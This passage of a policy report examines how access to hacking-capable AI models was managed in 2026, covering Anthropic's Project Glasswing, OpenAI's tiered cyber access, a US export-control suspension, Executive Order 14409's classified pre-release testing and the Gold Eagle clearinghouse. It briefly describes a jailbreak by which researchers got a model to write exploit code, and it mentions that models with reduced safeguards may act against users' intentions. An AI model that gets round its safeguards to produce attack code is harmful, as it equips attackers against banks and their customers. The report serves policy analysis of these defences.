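Canada's finance ministry met the Bank of Canada and bank executives on 10 April, three days after the meeting in Washington. A ministry spokesperson confirmed that they had discussed cyber security, including AI and Anthropic's new model, according to Claims Journal. Bloomberg described it as a meeting between the central bank and the country's main financial firms, so it is unclear whether the ministry led the meeting or only took part. The Canadian public learned the subject from an official source almost at once, whereas the first account of the Washington meeting came from leaks.

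In Britain the central bank moved first. By 10 April the Bank of England was planning to ask senior bank and insurance executives how they were preparing, according to a Telegraph report cited by Bloomberg. The British Treasury joined in May, when it issued its public statement with the Bank of England and the FCA. The statement avoided two weaknesses of the American meeting by reaching firms of every size and referring them to the NCSC for technical advice. But it came about five weeks later than the meeting, and a statement addressed to everyone may get less attention from a chief executive than a call from the finance minister.

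## Project Glasswing: a developer chooses who may use its model

Bessent and Powell could warn bank chiefs about Mythos Preview, but Anthropic decided which banks could use it. Instead of putting the model on general sale, the company gave it to chosen organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had an equally capable tool. The programme began with about 50 members, most of them American. By December 2026 any security professional could apply to use the model's successors, but the US government helped decide who got the least restricted version.

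### The partners and the terms

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model. Most members write software that many others use, so when one fixes a flaw, every customer who installs the patch benefits, including banks outside the programme.

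Members could use the model for defensive work, such as searching their code or running trial attacks on their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Members agreed to share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, which would have to deal with many of the reports of flaws found with the model.

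JPMorgan was the only bank Anthropic named. Bank of America had also been a member from the start, according to a source in a Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail (2026). Within a week, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley were testing the model too, and Trump administration officials were encouraging Wall Street to use it, as Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports.

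It was unclear how banks qualified for access. In a letter published by House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2026) on 8 June, Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, asked six bank chiefs what standards a bank had to meet besides being one of the world's systemically important banks. She also asked how the project's members were passing their findings to other American institutions. All of the six banks except Wells Fargo had said that they had access. Wells Fargo's chief executive was among those summoned to the April meeting.

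### What members found and fixed

In its first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said on 22 May that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks' latest release included more than five times as many patches as usual.

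Anthropic gave no total for the flaws that partners had repaired, and no figure for banks. In its one banking example, the model helped a partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

A company that finds a flaw in its own product can send it straight to the developers responsible. Flaws in open-source software take longer to fix, because the finder has to persuade someone else to fix them. Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Its staff or an outside security firm then had to reproduce each suspected flaw, reassess its severity, check that no fix already existed and write a report for the maintainers. In May, most of the flaws were still waiting for one of these steps.

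| Open-source flaws that the model rated high or critical, to 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Found by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |

Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, including some that it sent unchecked at their request. The maintainers had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Many reports were only a few weeks old, and a patch took two weeks on average. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. The patched share was no higher in November, when maintainers should have resolved most of the early reports, though the November count includes minor flaws.

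Banks outside the programme could also benefit from the repairs it led to. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use to encrypt connections and verify the identity of the other party. An attacker could have forged a certificate and set up a fake bank website that looked genuine to the customer. The maintainers patched the flaw, which protected customers of banks that had never used Mythos, provided that the makers of the affected devices passed the patch on.

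### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale around 23 April and changed its safeguards according to who was using it. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example in which the model refuses an ordinary user who asks for an exploit of a published flaw. It writes the exploit for a verified defender who wants to check that a patch works, but will not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered from 7 May to selected defenders of critical infrastructure, will run it. That model was little more skilled than GPT-5.5, because OpenAI had mainly trained it to refuse less.

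These tiers became part of Daybreak, OpenAI's wider programme for finding and repairing flaws. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes the programme as more open than Anthropic's approach but "still carefully gated". In August OpenAI divided Daybreak into a Blue tier for most defensive work and a Red tier for building exploits and attacking systems with permission. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the company's main model answered 2.0% of a set of advanced hacking requests in the Blue tier, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the new Red model, answered 95.0%. The choice of tier therefore matters much more to a bank's own testers, who need to attack its systems, than to staff who review code.

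OpenAI checks applicants' identity, monitors their use and requires them to attest that their work is authorised. A small bank could plausibly meet those conditions. Anthropic's initial test was harder to pass, because the company looked for organisations whose software mattered to very many people. But OpenAI also considers how much an applicant can strengthen cyber security for others, which favours large firms and security companies.

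### Europe waits

In late April, Reuters' sources expected European banks to get Mythos within days or weeks. Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, wanted all institutions to have it, to keep competition fair and prevent misuse. According to The Star's *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026), his colleague Michael Theurer found that German banks understood the threat but could not test which of their flaws the model would find.

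Anthropic also had trouble adding members at home, where the White House opposed its plan to admit about 70 more organisations, for a total of roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes the objection to concerns about security and a shortage of computing power. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson's reply that "compute is not a constraint".

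The wait for access continued through May. Anthropic missed a European Parliament hearing on Mythos, citing short notice, according to Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*. Frank Elderson of the ECB acknowledged that euro area banks had no access, Startmag reports. OpenAI saw an opportunity, and George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now runs its work with governments, wrote to the European Commission and member states to offer support, according to Payment Expert (2026). Britain was only slightly better off, as the few banks there with access were mainly the British arms of American lenders, a government AI adviser told Reuters in an interview carried by Euronext.

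On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the US government, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries to Project Glasswing. ENISA was the first EU body to be offered access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) also names NATO. The expansion still did not reach every EU country, according to the ESRB. Ten days after the expansion, many members lost access to the newest model.

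### The June suspension

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests related to hacking and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5 without those safeguards, only to Glasswing members, as an upgrade to Mythos Preview.

On 12 June the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the directive ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality right away, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

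Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern, which the company understood to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. If that is right, the order took a useful model away from defenders while doing little to hinder attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test.

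On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run critical infrastructure, around 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

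The ESRB's note of 7 July describes Glasswing as "effectively halted" and Anthropic's latest models as restricted to US nationals. These controls had ended a week earlier and, according to Anthropic, had never covered Mythos Preview. But the ESRB had reason to worry, because when the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners and some American ones.

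The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wants a law that sets out a transparent process based on technical facts. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

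For banks outside the United States, the episode showed that third-party concentration risk can have a political cause. A security team that had built its work around Mythos 5 could have lost access in one evening, without any mistake by the team or technical failure at Anthropic. Such a team needs a second model it can switch to, preferably from a developer in another country.

### From chosen partners to applicants

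Once Fable 5 was on general sale, Anthropic no longer restricted the underlying model, only certain uses of it, such as hacking and most work in biology and chemistry. In August it began offering finished products that use the model to find software flaws. Customers of Claude Security, its code-checking tool, can have Mythos 5 search their own programs, but they receive only a list of flaws and suggested patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, because the user cannot steer the model towards an attack. Some risk remains, since a list of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to anyone who stole it.

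In October Anthropic replaced the invitation system with three tiers that organisations could apply for, set out in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The first covers ordinary defensive work and is also open to individuals with identity documents. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications within two days. The second is for professional testers who need to build exploits. Glasswing members moved to the third, which is for testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfer infrastructure. Each organisation may have at most 25 users in that tier, and Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government.

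Prices fell as access widened. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost in April, so price alone is less likely to prevent a small bank from using the model.

### Who was left out

By June Glasswing had about 200 members. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It was choosing members whose software was so widely used that, in most cases, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, far more than an attack on any community bank could. Quartz reported that Anthropic had published guidance for firms without access, but these firms could not run the model on their own systems.

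Small banks still gained from patches to shared software, and since October they have been able to apply for the first tier. They need strong login protection and staff who can tell a real flaw from a false alarm and get it repaired. A bank that buys most of its software can do little about flaws in it except report them to the supplier, so it may gain more if the supplier has access to the model.

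Access was also uneven between countries. The June expansion reached organisations in more than 15 countries, so most countries had none in that group. Anthropic was looking for the most widely used software, which made it unlikely to prioritise poorer countries. Banks in those countries run many of the same programs as American banks and benefit from the same patches, but nobody with Mythos was checking their locally written payment software unless its maker had been admitted.

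### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic said Glasswing was meant to give defenders "a window of time" before similar models became generally available or reached attackers. Those two events happened at different times, so there are several ways to measure the defenders' lead.

| Comparable model | When it was available | Time after 7 April | Could attackers use it freely? |
|---|---|---|---|
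| GPT-5.5 | About 23 April | 16 days | No, it had safeguards against hacking |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 9 weeks | No, its classifiers blocked hacking |
| Chinese models that matched Mythos on simpler tests | About August | 4 months | Often, because many are free to download |
| Open-weight models that match the April Mythos on a whole network | About November, if they were still seven months behind | 7 months | Yes |

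Members' lead over other defenders was short because GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview's April result on The Last Ones. A bank outside Glasswing could buy a model of similar skill after 16 days, although the model's safeguards would block some of the bank's work. Members' lead over attackers was probably four to seven months, plus the several weeks many partners had used the model before the announcement. The seven-month figure is projected from how far behind open-weight models were in summer. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, but the lead would end once attackers had access to one.

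Repairs take up much of that time. If a software maker takes the full 90 days to write a patch and a bank takes another month to test and install it, a flaw found on the first day is fixed after four months, which uses up a four-month lead. With a seven-month lead, the bank can fix only the flaws found in the first three months before the lead ends. Many patches arrive much sooner, but others take longer.

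### The case for choosing, and the objections

Even so, a short lead can have lasting value, because patches made during it continue to protect users. A few dozen well-chosen software makers can protect far more people than the same number of banks. Giving the model to everyone without safeguards would have helped attackers immediately, and in May Anthropic did not believe any company had safeguards strong enough for a general release. OpenAI had taken a different view and was already selling GPT-5.5 with restrictions. Anthropic followed with Fable 5 two and a half weeks after its May statement, so either its safeguards improved very quickly or the case for keeping the model off sale had been weaker than it had seemed.

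Critics can fairly object that a private company was deciding which banks would be safer. Anthropic is accountable to its shareholders and bound by its contracts, but it is not accountable to depositors, and a bank it passed over had no obvious way to appeal. Government involvement only partly changed this, because the White House, which could slow an expansion, and Commerce, which could stop one, both answer to American voters. A European operator that wants the top tier to test its own payment system now depends on a review involving the US government. Anthropic says most operators of critical infrastructure don't need that tier, which limits the problem but does not remove it.

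Members may also gain commercially. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their clouds. The ESRB fears that restrictions on the most advanced features could give financial institutions outside the EU a significant competitive advantage. There is no public evidence yet that any bank lost business because it lacked Mythos, and the 16-day gap before GPT-5.5 suggests that the advantage from Mythos alone was modest. But even short delays would keep the same banks permanently behind if they recurred with every new generation of models.

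Wider access would reduce these inequalities but increase the chance of a leak. AllMind's *Anthropic Plan to Expand Mythos Access Is Opposed by White House* summarises an April Bloomberg report that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos, so even a small membership did not keep the model secure. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks, because people may misuse them and the models may act against their users' intentions.

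Extra access also does little good if nobody can make the repairs. Anthropic concluded within weeks that finding flaws was no longer the hard part, but most of its support was still free use of its models, including the $35 million fund for open-source security it announced in August. Models can also write patches, so free use may speed up repairs, but volunteer maintainers still have to find time to review each patch.

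## Executive Order 14409: government tests before a model is released

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026, ten days before the export control directive that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order lets developers give the government up to 30 days' early access to models that are very good at hacking, so that officials can examine them before release. It does not require developers to get a licence, but officials have persuaded one developer to hold back a model. Officials keep their test secret, so banks can learn little from it.

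*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts how the order nearly failed. In late May the White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, after Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks phoned the president to object. Some in the industry feared that a voluntary review could become a licensing system and slow American companies in their race with China. The draft had provided for 90 days of early access. Trump later signed a version with 30, a cut that Sacks called "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases, according to *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (Breaking Defense, 2026).

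### A secret benchmark and a label

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security until 1 August to design the programme. The Department of War was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's main electronic spying agency, and Homeland Security through CISA. The departments had to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The order does not describe the benchmark or the threshold.

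State laws in California, New York and Illinois instead define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). This threshold is public, so a developer can work out for itself whether its model exceeds it. But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and a smaller model that is good at writing code might be more dangerous than a larger one. Testing a model's skill directly is a better way to measure the danger, though only the people who run the test know the result.

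The NSA director makes the final decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the CISA director and other defence officials. The scope of that decision is less clear. The words "such a determination" follow a passage about setting the threshold, so the director may set the threshold as well as decide which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists reads the order this way in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), and objects that no qualified outsider could then catch a mistake. It proposes independent assessments by federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money.

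The NSA also wants the models for its own work. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). The agency was reportedly experimenting with Mythos to test American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Those foreign networks may run some of the same software as American banks. If the NSA found a flaw in that software, it could be tempted to keep it secret, while banks would want it fixed.

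### What the Treasury does and does not do

The Treasury helps design the benchmark, the threshold and the framework for early access. It also leads the creation of a clearinghouse for software flaws under another section of the order. That clearinghouse became Gold Eagle.

The Treasury does not decide which models are covered, and the NSA director does not have to consult it about that decision. The order also does not make the Treasury a tester or let it delay a release. Early access goes to "the Federal Government", with no list of agencies, so Treasury staff might see a model if the developer's terms allow it.

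The Treasury's part in the design could still matter to banks, because it is the only one of the three departments whose main business is finance. It could press for a test of whether a model can get from a stolen password to stopping a payment system, which the British ranges leave out. Banks cannot know whether it has done so, because the benchmark is classified.

### One model's path to release

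Suppose a developer plans to give a model with strong hacking skills to selected companies on 1 October and to put it on general sale on 1 November.

| Point in the process | What happens | Can the developer decline? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice, during development | The developer asks officials whether the model is a covered frontier model | Yes |
| Designation | The NSA director decides, using the classified benchmark | No |
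| Government access, from 1 September | Officials examine the model for up to 30 days | Yes, or it can offer fewer days |
| Choice of trusted partners | The developer and the government choose them together | Yes, it can choose alone |
| Release to partners, 1 October | Partners start using the model | The developer sets the date |
| General release, 1 November | Anyone can buy access | The developer sets the date and needs no approval |

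Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, objected to the second row. "You can decline the program," he wrote. "You can't decline the label." A developer could probably delay the label by keeping the model to itself, since the NSA would struggle to test a model it cannot run. After general release, the agency could test the model as a customer. The label imposes no duty on the developer, but it might worry customers or attract attention from other parts of the government.

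If the developer agrees to early access, the model goes into a high-security environment with restricted access and detailed logs of who uses it. These terms come from the unpublished August framework, which people briefed on it described to Axios (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions close to the finished product. This is sensible because a later version of Mythos Preview was considerably better at hacking than the April one in the British tests.

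The 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as a review before public release. In the example, officials would first see the model 61 days before the public. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long partners may have the model before the public does. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* warns that a developer and the government could restrict a model to themselves and trusted partners indefinitely.

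The order doesn't say what the 30 days are for, so it is hard to judge whether they are enough. They are ample for measuring a model's skill, since GPT-6 Astra's median run on Britain's hardest cyber range took less than two days. They are short for fixing the flaws a model finds, because software makers are slow to write patches and banks are slow to install them. The length of the review period also affects reviewers' workload. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. At that rate, officials would have had about six models under review at any time with a 90-day period and about two with a 30-day period.

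The order gives officials no remedy if they conclude that a model is too dangerous to release. The law firm Jones Walker argues that the programme therefore lacks "the ability to say no", which separates oversight from observation. But the government can say no by other means. The clause against licensing limits only Section 3, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. These include export control, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic.

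### What happened after June

Some government testing began before the order. In May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The clearest delay involved GPT-5.6, before the framework existed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the model at first to a few government-approved partners. A source explained that the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI had planned a general release on 26 June but delayed it by 13 days, to 9 July, while CAISI tested the model. OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington during the testing to answer questions. Quartz (2026) reports that, without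 a formal process, each company was improvising its own way of keeping officials informed.

The White House said it had finished the framework on time. Its staff presented the framework on 4 August to companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google also attended. Attendance does not show that a company has agreed to take part in the programme, and the government has not published a list of developers that have. Three weeks after the meeting, Kosiba would not name any.

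GPT-6 Astra is the best evidence that reviews took place under the framework. *OpenAI's Upcoming Astra Model Completes Voluntary U.S. Government Safety Review* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed before the model's release on 3 September that it had completed the voluntary government review. OpenAI had also slowed the release, but Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) attributes this to the company's own finding that Astra might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber security, which suggests that the government did not cause the delay.

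The framework presented in August left out open-weight models. This is a large gap, because testing before release is the last chance to act on problems found in those models. But a voluntary American test would probably not have stopped the DeepSeek model used in the South Korean attacks. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the US government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

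The administration also wants American open-weight models to succeed. On the day officials told companies about the exemption, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said he wanted the whole world to prefer these models, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Officials told the companies that they might add open-weight models to the tests later. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cites a WIRED report that, by 13 August, the White House was preparing to include those that reach the frontier. The White House has not publicly confirmed the change.

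The White House had still not published the framework by 13 October, and outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). At the end of September, six developers signed a separate pledge on internal controls and independent audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports no means of enforcing it.

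### What a bank can learn from a secret test

PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) suggests that banks may come to treat a government review as a sign of trustworthiness when they choose an AI supplier. Based on what is publicly known, that would be a mistake, because the benchmark measures how well a model can hack, while a buyer wants to know whether the model is reliable and hard to misuse. The government has also announced no pass mark, so completing a review does not mean that a model passed it.

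A bank also has to consider that attackers might use the model against it. If the government published the label, the bank would learn only that the model had crossed an unknown threshold. If the threshold were 60 points out of 100, for example, models scoring 61 and 95 would carry the same label, though the bank might need to patch its systems much faster in response to the second.

A missing label is even harder to interpret. Suppose that developers release ten models, four of them above the threshold, and that the developers of two of those four decline testing. The bank sees two labelled models and eight unlabelled ones, two of which are above the threshold. If officials had tested all ten, none of the unlabelled models would be above the threshold. The government could help banks tell these situations apart by publishing a list of the models it has tested, without revealing anything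 about the test itself.

A bank that becomes a trusted partner is much better placed than other banks because it can try the model on its own systems. Supervisors could help the other banks without revealing any scores, for instance by telling all banks to patch their systems faster. The order neither provides for such warnings nor rules them out.

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Detailed hacking tests could show attackers how to evaluate and improve their own systems, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out. A developer that knew the questions could also train its model on them, which would make the scores meaningless.

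These reasons do not explain why the programme's rules are also secret. The order classifies only the benchmark. Publishing who reviews a model, or how the government picks trusted partners, would not help anyone hack. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and wrote that "secret, voluntary rules" cannot regulate such an important technology. The White House declined to comment on its plans to withhold the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

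Britain's AI Security Institute shows how much a government can publish. In its report on the Zero Energy range, it gave success rates, running times and costs, and disclosed that a misconfigured router had made the test easier. A bank can allow for that fault when it reads the results, but would not know if the NSA's benchmark had a similar one. However, the institute did not publish its results for GPT-6 Astra on that range until almost three months after the model's release.

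CAISI, the US tester, used to publish its findings too, and released an evaluation of a DeepSeek model as recently as 1 May. In June *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining the unit in. After reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, Senator Ted Budd asked two White House officials in the *CAISI Letter* (2026) to let it publish as far as possible, arguing that its work had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He also wanted CAISI and the NSA to work together. That could give banks public results from ordinary tests while the most sensitive ones stayed classified.

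### Help for community banks

The order has a separate provision to help small banks get better cyber security tools. It gave the Department of Homeland Security 30 days, until 2 July, to issue directives and guidance through CISA that would make these tools and related services easier to get for operators of critical infrastructure, such as community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities. The help can include covered frontier models "where appropriate".

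The American Banker headline *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models* overstates what the order does. CISA can arrange introductions, negotiate terms or offer its own services, but the order does not require any developer to supply a bank and provides no new money. It is unclear how many community banks, if any, have received a model this way.

The Independent Community Bankers of America, a trade association, still welcomed the order, which formally recognised community banks as critical infrastructure. The reference to services may be more useful to these banks than the one to models. A bank with only a few technicians would probably gain more from a service that finds flaws and explains how to fix them than from a model its staff had to run themselves.

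### How voluntary is it?

Some critics consider the programme too weak. Mark Montgomery, who runs the AI company Kyield, wrote on LinkedIn that voluntary compliance was "nothing more than theater", and the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit, wants Congress to make the reviews mandatory. The administration's answer is the one Trump gave in May, that the United States is ahead of China and he does not want to get in the way of that lead.

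Other critics argue that developers have less choice than the order suggests. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a centre-left think tank, calls the programme "voluntary" in name only. The centre-right Foundation for American Innovation reached much the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026), after the government restricted Anthropic's models and then OpenAI's.

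When reporters wrote that OpenAI had a "green light" for GPT-5.6, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies", according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

The official was right about the order, but the government's conduct supports the critics. Its request to OpenAI came about two weeks after the directive against Anthropic, so OpenAI had reason to fear the same treatment if it refused. Altman called the limited launch "bad news", and the company said this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default", as WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also used the word "approve" for Fable 5, which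 is hard to reconcile with the claim that no approval exists.

The order was not the only source of this pressure. Frazier and Rozenshtein, writing before Trump signed it, judged the programme worthwhile despite its drawbacks. They warned that without an order the government would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms set case by case. The GPT-5.6 case fits that description, since officials intervened before they had a framework. Agreed rules could protect developers, who could cite them when an official asks for more.

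Only companies that have seen the secret rules get that protection. Just Security argues that the process suits the largest developers, who can help write the terms and influence who becomes a trusted partner. Banks that want to become partners could face similar favouritism. The Federation of American Scientists wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, to publish criteria for trusted partners, which would at least let a bank see whether it qualifies.

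## Gold Eagle: sharing software flaws through the US Treasury

Executive Order 14409 also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for the large number of software flaws that AI models were finding, and on 14 July the White House (2026) announced one called Gold Eagle. A central body can sort the reports before overloaded open-source maintainers have to read them. But Gold Eagle cannot make anyone write or install a patch, and firms have good reasons not to tell it everything they know.

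### Who runs it and who takes part

The legal basis is a single paragraph of the order, Section 2(d), which makes the Treasury Secretary responsible for forming the clearinghouse in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate searches for flaws, check the results, decide which repairs are most urgent and help distribute the patches. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. Gold Eagle received no new powers or budget, since the White House said it would use the government's "existing authorities and resources".

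The clearinghouse is based in the Treasury, with support from the Department of War, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. CISA has the clearest technical job, because it already had a system for receiving reports of flaws. The NSA's role is unclear, because the launch statement mentions only its parent, the Department of War, and gives neither a specific task. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not said which agency would run daily operations.

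The administration has not named the participating firms either. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Anthropic has said it will take part, but the launch statement names no banks. Without a list of members, a bank cannot tell whether its main software suppliers are taking part.

### What happens to a report

On 14 August CISA and the Treasury released a reporting tool, also called Gold Eagle. It takes in large numbers of reports produced with AI, removes duplicates and helps check the rest. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) explains that qualifying reports then open a case in VINCE, the platform CISA already used to coordinate repairs. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs VINCE, and analysts at its CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) handle the cases. CISA tells people with ordinary reports to keep using VINCE directly. A bank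 under attack has to report the attack through other channels.

Suppose a bank uses an AI model to search an open-source library that reads payment messages, and finds that an overlong message would let an attacker run programs on the bank's server. If the bank reports the flaw through VINCE, the report gets a tracking number and stays "pending" while coordinators ask any questions they have, according to CERT/CC's *Case Handling*. The bank can stay anonymous, but it can then take only a limited part in later discussions of the case.

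The next step is to check whether the flaw is new. *Insights into the CVD Process* (Bean, 2026) describes how analysts compare a report with published flaws and their own old cases. Duplicates can be hard to recognize because two finders can make a program crash in different ways through the same error. Wrongly merging two different errors would be worse than missing a duplicate, since the second error might remain unfixed after the first was fixed.

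Someone also has to confirm that the flaw is real. VINCE uses AI to analyse and rank reports before they reach CERT/CC's analysts. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security firm Chainguard, considers the worry about false reports "a bit outdated" because users of Mythos and similar models have become better at filtering them, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). But maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, according to the security firm VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Curl is only one project, but the rejections suggest that checking is still worth the time.

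Gold Eagle then has to rank the flaw against others. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, argues in the firm's paper *Gold Eagle* that no central ranking can suit everyone. CISA gives federal agencies four criteria for deciding which patches to install first, and Moussouris considers two or three of them subjective and specific to each organisation. One bank might use the library in the example to read payments from the internet, while another might have it only in an unused program. Gold Eagle can tell both banks how dangerous the flaw is in general, but each has to decide how soon to act.

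Once a case is open, an analyst puts the bank in touch with the library's maintainers. The clearinghouse could also tell companies that have built the library into their products about the flaw. The bank probably could not identify these companies itself. This may be the clearinghouse's most useful function, because a supplier that hears early can prepare its own update and shorten the upstream patch gap described earlier.

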